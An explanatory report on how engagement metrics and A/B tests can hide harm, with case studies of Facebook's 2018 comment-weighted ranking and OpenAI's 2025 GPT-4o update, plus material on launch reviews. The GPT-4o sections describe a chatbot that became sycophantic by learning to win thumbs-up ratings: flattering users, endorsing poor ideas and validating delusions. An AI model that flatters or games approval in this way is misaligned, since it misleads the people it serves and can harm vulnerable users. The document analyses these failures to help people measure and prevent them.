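A team would do better to pick three or four guardrails it cares about, and to set each margin by how much harm is acceptable before it works out how many users it has. If it can't get more users, it might be tempted to widen its margins or drop a guardrail. Schultzberg and colleagues have seen experimenters leave out a metric because it would need too large a sample. They point out that if people still consider that metric when they decide whether to ship, leaving it out only makes the risk harder to manage.

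### The homework team's A/B test

Suppose the invented homework team tests its suggested questions on 40,000 students for four weeks, giving the feature to half of them. Its success metric is messages per student per week. Its guardrail is the share of end-of-topic quiz questions that students solve, and both groups get the same quizzes. The team and its maths teacher agree beforehand not to accept a drop of more than 1 percentage point in that share.

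| | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per student per week | 10.0 | 10.8 | +8% |
| Typed messages only | 10.0 | 7.6 | −24% |
| Quiz questions solved | 62.0% | 60.5% | −1.5 points (95% interval −2.1 to −0.9) |

The feature does not ship, because the lower end of the interval is −2.1 and it would have to be above −1 to pass. The upper end is −0.9, so the true loss could be just within the limit, but passing requires evidence that it is. The whole interval is also below zero, so students are significantly worse at solving questions, and the feature would fail Spotify's rule for that reason too.

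The experiment was large enough that a feature with no effect on solving would have passed about nine times in ten, if students' individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points.

Without the quiz, the team would have seen an 8% rise and probably celebrated. The offline test would not have revealed the problem either, because the teachers' ratings went up slightly as the predicted number of messages rose from 10 to 13. The teachers were rating single replies, but the live data suggest a harm that builds up over several conversations, as students tap suggestions instead of thinking of their own questions. The team had listed this harm in its workshop, with a fall below 8 typed messages a week as the warning sign, and the data analyst now reports that this fall has happened.

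The team could show suggestions only after a student has typed an attempt at the problem, and run a new test. It should not raise the margin to 2.5 points after seeing the result, or search for a group of students in which the feature happens to pass. The team should also settle, before the next test starts, whether anyone in the company may overrule the result.

### Checking a quick metric against a slow outcome

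The quiz is also a proxy, since the team cares whether students can still do the maths next year. A company can check how well such a measure predicts a long-term outcome, but comparing users is not enough, because keen users may score well on both regardless of the feature. Kohavi and Longbotham note that users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because they tend to be heavy users.

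A better method is to compare past experiments. For each A/B test, the analyst checks whether the effect on the quick metric agrees with the later effect on the slow outcome, then counts how often this happens. *PROXIMA* cites a Netflix study that did this with 200 A/B tests containing 1,098 new versions. Predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with the results at 63 days in 95% of cases, and 79% of the launches recommended from them were right. That is accurate enough to be useful, but about one in five recommended launches was a mistake, and 63 days is short compared with a school year.

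Across many experiments, chance differences between groups also make a proxy look better than it is. If one group happens to contain keener students, it may have both better quiz scores and better exam results, even if the feature affected neither. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then measure the effect on quiz scores in one half and on exam results in the other.

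A proxy that works on average can still mislead for some users. *PROXIMA* gives the example of watch time, which might predict that new users will stay but be a sign of fatigue in heavy users. It measures this problem with a "fragility rate", the share of cases in which the effect on the proxy within a user group points in the opposite direction from the long-term effect on everyone. The rate was 13% in an advertising dataset and 68% in data from a short-video app.

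*PROXIMA* bases these figures on simulated A/B tests and does not correct them for chance. In a small group with almost no real effect, the direction is close to random. *PROXIMA* also compares each group's proxy with the long-term result for everyone, not for that group. A flagged group may therefore be one that the feature really does harm, in which case the proxy is right and the average is misleading. This is a good reason to look closely at flagged groups in a consequence review. *PROXIMA*, however, treats a rate below 70% as acceptable if the overall direction is usually right.

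The paper's main result is that decisions based on the best proxies agreed with the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the long-term outcome improved in 79 of the 80 simulated tests. A company that shipped every change without checking the proxies would have done equally well.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Sometimes the quickest way to check an engagement metric is to ask people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how each user would respond, such as by replying, retweeting or lingering. In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a list of the newest tweets.

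In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Readers liked the ranked tweets only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets were also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. A test that measured only time spent would have missed all of this. The ranking would even have passed a guardrail based on the average score in a satisfaction survey, because the problem appeared only when the scores were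 broken down by type of tweet.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship compared with Twitter's ranking, but largely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore a proxy with its own flaws, and optimising hard for it might give people a very one-sided feed. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side was a small change that helped a lot.

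The study could rearrange only about twenty tweets per person, so results might differ on a real platform with millions to choose from. It also measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. Other studies, including experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months, found that ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about the other side in general.

### What users learn over months

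Most A/B tests last a few weeks, but some effects take longer to appear because users change their behaviour in response to the feature. Google found that showing more search ads produces more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them, an effect known as ads blindness.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why simply running the test for longer didn't work. Learning has a small effect compared with the immediate effect of showing more ads, and the immediate effect changes with the season and with other updates to the system. They found it basically impossible to separate the two effects with statistical modelling, so they changed the experiment.

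Their solution was a *post-period*, in which both groups see the same ads after one group has seen more ads for about three months. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what users learned in the earlier months. This method gives no results until the end, so to follow the change as it happened, Google also showed the extra ads to a fresh random set of users each day, who saw the normal number on other days. On any given day, these users and the long-term group saw the same ads, so any difference in clicks came from their different histories.

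The learning was fast at first and then levelled off. If such an effect takes 30 days to reach half its final size, a two-week test will end when the effect has reached about 28% of that size.

What people learned depended mostly on quality. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that people clicked less after seeing irrelevant ads or landing on poor pages, and more after good ones. Google used these results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, and to give more weight to user satisfaction when it ranks ads. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. But the model rests on a few long studies, and Hohnhold and colleagues found the effects of interface changes much harder to predict than those of ad changes.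 A team adding buttons to a chatbot should probably run its own long test instead of relying on a similar model.

The homework team could run a similar post-period for its revised feature. At the end of term, it would turn off the suggestions for everyone for two weeks and give both groups the same quizzes. If the students who had used suggestions did worse, the team would know that using them for a term had weakened their ability to work alone.

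### Holdout groups

A *holdout group* is a set of users who stay on the old version for months so that a company can measure slow effects. The company can withhold a single feature from them or every change it makes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests and keep a group of users out of all of them to measure the combined effect of the changes. He and his colleagues used Facebook's holdout group to study whether online ads make people better or worse off, which would otherwise have required an experiment lasting years.

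*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists several problems with long experiments, including unstable cookies (the small files that websites use to recognise a browser) and survivorship bias. When people delete their cookies, a website may treat them as new users and put them in the other group, which makes the comparison less reliable. Survivorship bias arises when a feature drives away the people it annoys most, because those who remain may look quite satisfied. The homework team can avoid the cookie problem because students log in. To avoid survivorship bias, it should give the final quiz to everyone who started the experiment, including students who have stopped using the chatbot.

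People in a holdout may also miss real improvements for a year. For a school product, the company should probably tell schools about the holdout and end it early if a feature helps a lot.

### Harms that can pass every test

**Effects between users.** An A/B test assumes that what one person gets does not affect anyone else. If students who see suggestions share them with classmates who don't, the two groups will become more alike and the measured effect will shrink. The team could instead assign whole classes at random, but it would need more students because classmates tend to have similar scores. With 25 students per class and a correlation of 0.1 between classmates' scores, it would need 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many.

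Even a holdout can't measure effects that reach everybody. Milli and colleagues note that if people learn to write the angry tweets that a ranking rewards, those tweets will also appear in the feeds of users who don't have the ranking. Hohnhold and colleagues make a similar point about advertisers, whose reactions don't appear in an experiment that randomises users. If teachers respond to the chatbot by setting longer homework, students without the chatbot will get the longer homework too.

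**Harm to a small group.** INFORMS's *Beware the Metric Trap* (2025) describes a company that judged its service by average delivery time. When the company expanded into smaller markets, customers there got worse service, but the average still looked great. In the homework experiment, suppose the share of quiz questions solved falls by 20 points for the 1% of students who are still learning English and stays the same for everyone else. The overall share falls by only 0.2 points, and the feature would pass its guardrail about three times in four.

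The harm would be obvious if the team looked at that group separately, because with 200 such students on each side, the interval would be about 6 points either way, much smaller than the 20-point fall. But it is hard to know which group to check, and a team that checks forty will get about two false alarms at the 5% threshold. It should therefore name a few groups in advance and repeat the test for any that look bad. It should also define the groups with data from before the experiment, because the feature may change which students count as "very active", for example.

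Even then, an experiment cannot detect very rare harms. If a feature seriously harms one student in 10,000, a group of 20,000 will contain about two cases, which no statistical test can distinguish from chance. To find these harms, someone has to read the complaints and the conversations.

**Many small launches.** Suppose the homework company ships twelve features in a year, and each truly lowers the share of questions solved by 0.3 points. In experiments as large as the one above, a feature with that effect passes a 1-point guardrail about 65% of the time. Together, the twelve features lower the share by 3.6 points, far more than the company would have accepted in a single launch.

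Much of this would not show up in the company's records. Features are more likely to pass if chance makes their losses look small, so the twelve that shipped would show an average loss of about 0.13 points and a total of only 1.5. Gains, by contrast, would be overstated. Kohavi simulated underpowered experiments, with only a 10% chance of detecting a true gain of 5%, and the average gain reported in the statistically significant ones was 19%. A company that adds up its launch reports will therefore tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the harm.

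The company can measure the total effect directly by keeping a holdout group that gets none of the twelve features. If the chatbot has 400,000 students and 5% of them stay on last year's version, the company can measure the difference to within about 0.4 points and would easily detect a loss of 3.6 points. It can also add a yearly limit to the limit for each launch, for example 1 point in total, and count every estimated loss towards it. Because those estimates tend to be too low, the company should check them against the holdout group each term, while it can still find and remove the features responsible.

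## Two launches that looked good on their metrics

Facebook changed how it ranked posts in January 2018, and OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. Both companies tested their change beforehand, liked the metrics, and later reversed part or all of it. Outsiders seldom learn what a company knew before a launch, but these two cases are well documented. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large set of internal documents to Congress. OpenAI published an explanation, and journalists have also interviewed its employees.

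### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook's News Feed is the list of posts that users see when they open the app. Through 2017, users commented on, liked and reshared posts less, and wrote fewer of their own. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reports that in December the company quickly came up with a plan to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes a data scientist's later memo saying that Facebook teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected video and other professional content.

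The change also had a decent goal. Research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would prioritise posts that start conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company was accepting a loss on one proxy, time spent, to gain on another that it thought was closer to what users needed.

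Hagey and Horwitz give the points for each interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (such as "love" or "angry"), reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) adds that even a comment of just "yes" or a full stop counted as much as 15 likes.

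Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji indicates a stronger response than a like because it takes one more step. That is plausible, but a strong response can be hostile. Ignoring the multipliers, a wedding photo with 1,000 likes scored slightly lower than a post with 34 significant comments, whether those comments were congratulations or insults. Facebook later planned to filter bullying out of the metric, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's directory of the leaked documents, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

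### What Facebook learned, and when

Merrill and Oremus describe an early warning about the emoji weights. A staff member wrote that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In an article on Canal Meio, a company spokesperson later said that Facebook had tested various versions of the system before launch and done significant research.

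The results of Facebook's tests in August 2018 were roughly what it wanted. Time spent fell, as predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. One internal memo also reported that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. A team looking only at these results would have had good reason to keep the change.

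That same summer, however, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. The directory of leaked documents also lists a survey of a 2018 ranking holdout, so the company had at least some of the means to look for slow effects.

In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Peretti had a motive to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But he was also describing his own staff's incentives, which he knew better than Facebook did.

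By April 2019, Facebook's researchers had heard much the same from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had moved its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack opponents so harshly but used what worked. These are self-reports from people with an interest in blaming the algorithm, though the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed the shift in tone, because users in the control group could see the angrier posts too.

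Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. An outside report from the same year, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many pages.

Another discovery that year was that demoting a post could fail if its score was extremely high. The average post scored a few hundred points, but there was no upper limit, and a few posts reached as much as a billion. Facebook could demote a post it judged harmful by halving its score, but a post with a billion points would still have 500 million, easily enough to put it at the top of a feed.

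### Which fixes Facebook accepted

The leaked documents record several attempts to change the formula.

| When | Change or proposal | Did Facebook adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut every emoji reaction from 5 points to 4 | Yes |
| April 2019 | Demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions | Yes, though its use and effects are unclear |
| July 2019 | Cut several reactions, including "angry", to the value of a like or to nothing | No |
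| Late 2019 | Reduce the value of "angry", or remove the button | No |
| Spring 2020 | Stop boosting civic and health posts that long chains of users are likely to share or comment on | Yes |
| April 2020 | Extend that change to other subjects | No |
| 2020 | Cut every reaction to 1.5 points | Yes |
| September 2020 | Cut "angry" to 0 and raise "love" and "sad" to 2 | Yes |

The refusals had different reasons. The July 2019 proposal was already planned for worldwide expansion when someone stopped it, and a staff member later wrote that Facebook had chosen caution because it didn't want to treat emotions differently. That reason has some merit. In the internal debates, one employee pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes might depend on posts that make people angry.

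The refusal in April 2020 is harder to defend. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on divisive content, wrote after a meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing the wider change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". That condition used MSI to judge a fix to MSI. If part of a score comes from harmful interactions, removing them will lower it, so the more harm a fix prevents, the more likely this rule is to block it. The invented homework team would face the same problem if it had already released its suggested questions. Withdrawing them would cut messages from 10.8 a week to 10, and a rule against any material loss would keep the feature in place however badly students did on the quizzes.

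When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were as active on Facebook as before, although the company had feared a loss of engagement for years. However, Facebook made other adjustments at the same time, such as no longer counting one-character comments, so the cut may not have caused all of the improvement. The result also doesn't show that the change Zuckerberg refused would have left engagement unaffected.

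The Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that press coverage exaggerated the importance of anger, since people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. The figures partly support this. In 2020, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At the original weights, anger would have contributed less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. But ranking compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the worst ones. A better objection is that comments probably mattered more than angry reactions. Even at 15 points each, the 16,000 comments on BuzzFeed's post would have been worth as much as 48,000 angry reactions.

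Facebook said publicly that encouraging conversations between friends and family was still a sound goal and that it kept refining the formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some ways, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. His answer would be stronger if Facebook had accepted that team's proposals sooner. A spokesman also denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing in some countries long before Facebook. That denial is fair, but it addresses a much bigger accusation than the one in the documents, which was that the formula made the feed angrier.

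### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025 was GPT-4o. OpenAI's engineers tested many small changes to its training separately, combined the promising ones into a single model, and evaluated the result. The April update included fresher data, changes to how the model used memory, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Using the ratings made sense, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

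OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one. A new signal from ratings prefers the flattering answer by 2 points, and a second new signal prefers it by 1.5. Each new signal takes 20% of the total weight:

- **Ratings only:** 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the frank answer wins.
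- **Second signal only:** 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5, so the frank answer wins.
- **Both:** 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.1, so the flattering answer wins.

Testing the two signals separately would reveal nothing wrong. The team would have to test the combined model, then remove one change at a time to find the cause.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI required before deployment measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

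The A/B test also looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the metrics in its A/B tests. A model trained to win approval will probably win more of it in a test, even if its answers are no more useful.

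The last check was hands-on use by experienced staff, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, and three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the sycophancy before launch.

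OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and what it called subjective flags. It launched the update because users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

### The rollback and what OpenAI promised

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd praise. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a reply from ChatGPT that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

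In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to change its launch process. It would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it lacked exact measurements or A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

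These promises address the failures OpenAI described, but the rollback restored a version from late March, GG, that was itself reportedly too sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

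An A/B test measures the difference between two models, so comparing HH's users only with GG's would have missed any flattery common to both. A test for sycophancy therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with the current model.

### Whether returning users are better off

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. OpenAI also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

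Return rates are a better measure than minutes, because a person who gets a quick answer and leaves can still count as a success. But HH had done well on this kind of metric, which doesn't distinguish between someone who comes back every day because ChatGPT helps with work and someone who comes back because it has become their only confidant.

OpenAI had some evidence on this before the August statement. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and asked 981 recruits to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused their problems, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. Either way, a high return rate is poor evidence that these users are doing well.

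Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The cases don't show how often such crises happen or what ChatGPT caused. They also can't all be blamed on HH, which was available for only a few days, while GG remained the default for months.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and outside experts found it safer. It validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. OpenAI then examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. At that rate, if each group in an A/B test had 100,000 users, about 70 people using the old version would show such signs. An increase to 140 with the new version would be obvious, but an increase to 84 could easily be chance.

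Some users found the safer model cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that it wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. A memo linked to the announcement included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal created pressure to raise a metric closely related to the one that had favoured HH, though it doesn't mean OpenAI had abandoned its stated aim of "healthy engagement".

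### Sycophancy in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often its chatbot, Claude, flattered people or gave in to them. The researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and identified about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. Another Claude model then judged whether the responses were sycophantic, for example by checking whether Claude was willing to disagree and whether its praise was proportionate to an idea's merit.

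| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| Those in which the user pushed back | 18% |

An overall sycophancy rate of 9% could look acceptable on a dashboard, but the rate in conversations about relationships was nearly three times as high. Those conversations made up 12% of the total and, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. One common failure was agreeing that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

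Anthropic used the patterns it found to write training scenarios about relationships. It tested the resulting models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if they had written the earlier replies themselves. The test is deliberately difficult, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have written. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

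The measurement has weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. A Claude model did the grading, and people checked only a small subset. The company can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. The conversations for the difficult test came from users who had pressed the feedback button, so they may not be typical. The rates also apply only to Claude. PPC Land mentions a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations from November 2025, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That suggests sycophancy but doesn't measure how often it occurs, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

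### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its complaint quotes the company's admission, in its explanation of the April update, that GPT-4o had become overly supportive. The same month, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. The subpoena demanded records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

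Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. They mainly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to raise engagement and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

These are allegations, and what is known about the 2025 update supports only part of them. OpenAI chose a version that brought people back more often, despite its own testers' doubts. That is evidence that engagement influenced the decision, but it is far from showing that OpenAI wanted users to become dependent. A company that wanted this would probably not have withdrawn the update within days.

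OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company also wants industry-wide rules. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports OpenAI's figures that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.

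The average is reassuring about typical teenagers but not about the ones most at risk. If 1% of them spent five hours a day talking to ChatGPT, they would add only three minutes to the average. It would be more useful to know how many teenagers use it for several hours a day and how they are doing.

### Which questions would have helped

Facebook could have found its main problem while the formula was still a written design, by asking how a publisher could most easily earn 30-point comments. Anyone who had run a busy Facebook page could have answered that starting an argument would do it. The early warning about controversial posts shows that the problem was foreseeable at the time. But it would have been much harder to predict that parties in several countries would change what they posted, or by how much. To detect that, Facebook needed to monitor the people writing posts as well as those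 reading them, for example by tracking what share of posts from political pages were attacks.

After the surveys and the 2019 research, Facebook mostly knew what was wrong. It still needed to find out how much engagement it would lose by changing the weights. Managers had reason to worry about this, because nobody could have known in July 2019 that cutting the angry reaction's weight to zero would not reduce engagement. But Facebook routinely ran experiments, so they can reasonably be blamed for leaving the question open for another 14 months.

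For GPT-4o, the equivalent design question was how a model could earn a thumbs-up without helping anyone. Flattery was already known to be one way. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had written guidelines instructing its models to avoid it. In 2024, Williams and colleagues had also produced harmful forms of sycophancy by training chatbots on simulated users' ratings.

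OpenAI could have run a basic offline test with little effort by giving both models 200 bad plans and counting how many each one endorsed. If the old model endorsed 40 and the new one 80, the difference would be far too large to be chance. We can't know whether HH would have failed such a test, but it probably would have, given how quickly users noticed the flattery. Skipping the test is therefore the clearest mistake in the case, and a reviewer could identify it without knowing how the launch turned out.

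The testers' doubts are harder to judge fairly. Hindsight makes "slightly off" sound decisive, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt the same about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in twenty is seriously flawed, and testers object to 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the others. An update they objected to would then have about a 17% chance of being seriously flawed. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, that would still justify delaying the launch for a few days to find out what the testers had noticed.

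Saying that OpenAI should have foreseen how much the flattery would matter to vulnerable people is also partly hindsight. The company wrote that it had not seen so much use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. But one of its policy researchers, Gretchen Krueger, had worried about emotionally vulnerable users in 2020. In March 2025, a month before the launch, Altman received a run of strange emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into them.

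## Who runs the review and who can stop a launch

OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before it launched, and Facebook's researchers proposed changes to its points formula more than a year before the company made them. In both cases, the people who saw the problem could only advise. Whether a review changes anything depends partly on what a company decides long before a launch, such as which features get a review and who has the final say when the reviewer and the team disagree.

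### What triggers a review

The simplest rule is to review everything. Microsoft (2022) did this for AI in the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI products. Every team building an AI system fills in an impact assessment, typically while still working out what the product is for, and needs its reviewers' approval before development starts. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

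Microsoft uses narrower criteria to identify systems that need more than a form. A system counts as a "Sensitive Use" if its use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Teams report these cases to the company's central Office of Responsible AI. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also reviewed more than 450 Sensitive Uses, almost a quarter of all those submitted since 2019.

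To handle this many cases, Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Factual questions are a good choice because a team in a hurry can more easily convince itself that a product is "low risk" than misreport whether it remembers users between conversations.

These triggers could still miss a change to a metric. If the invented homework team were at Microsoft, it would need an assessment for its suggested questions, but perhaps not for a later decision to count messages differently, because that adds no new use. A team can add its own triggers for a new counting rule, a new source of optimisation pressure, or any edit to the model's instructions. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effects, since a one-line edit to those instructions could multiply the number of messages.

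### Who carries it out

The feature team knows the product best but also wants to launch it. At Microsoft, that team writes the assessment, using a form that Microsoft (2022) published alongside the Standard. The team lists everyone the system affects, with the benefits and harms for each, and then describes how the system could fail and how people could misuse it.

This form has no box for what happens if the system succeeds far more than expected, which a consequence review needs to cover. The Standard comes closer, because it requires the team to document how well each model's output represents the concept it is supposed to represent. Asking how well messages represent understanding would cover much of what the homework team discussed in its workshop, but the rule applies to a model's inputs and outputs, not to the metric the company uses to judge the product.

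The statement that reviewers sign is also fairly weak. They confirm only that the document benefited from collaboration and different kinds of expertise, not that its conclusions are right. Other organisations can use the form too. Whitman, Atkinson and Garland filled it in for GovGPT, a pilot chatbot for New Zealand government information, and named a head of AI and a senior lawyer as reviewers.

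A separate internal team can be more independent. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-stage audit that such a team would carry out before launch.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for, whom it could affect and which company principles apply | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
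| Mapping | Interview the people building it and begin an FMEA, which scores possible failures | Record of who is involved, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the team has documented its work | Checklist, descriptions of the model and its data |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the biggest risks | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
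| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for fixes, history of the design, summary report |

The product team supplies the requirements and technical descriptions, the auditors write the ethical review and the impact assessment, and both groups work on the plan for fixes. The interviews are especially useful when reviewing a metric, because Raji and colleagues want auditors to note what the measurements leave out. They also suggest asking people, after a first assessment, whether they might later have reason to regret the decision.

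One example from Raji and colleagues is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. In the mapping stage, auditors find that it could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces or let customers choose whether to use the automatic trigger. The example is hypothetical, so it can't show whether an audit finds more problems than a cheaper workshop. Raji and colleagues admit that the process is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they leave open how a company should choose which products to audit.

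Internal auditors share the company's interests. Outsiders have less reason to go easy on a product, but they often see only its outputs, and only after release. Microsoft brings some in earlier. Over the past year, it worked with ten firms with general experience of testing AI for risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological weapons. For a school chatbot, an outside maths teacher would probably be more useful than any of these.

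### Advice, approval and escalation

Under the 2022 Standard, Microsoft's teams set "Responsible Release Criteria" in advance. If a system misses a criterion for human oversight, for example, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap until the system meets it. A missed criterion therefore doesn't automatically stop a launch. That is reasonable for small shortfalls but too lenient for serious ones, unless the reviewers can reject the plan. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so its current rules may differ.

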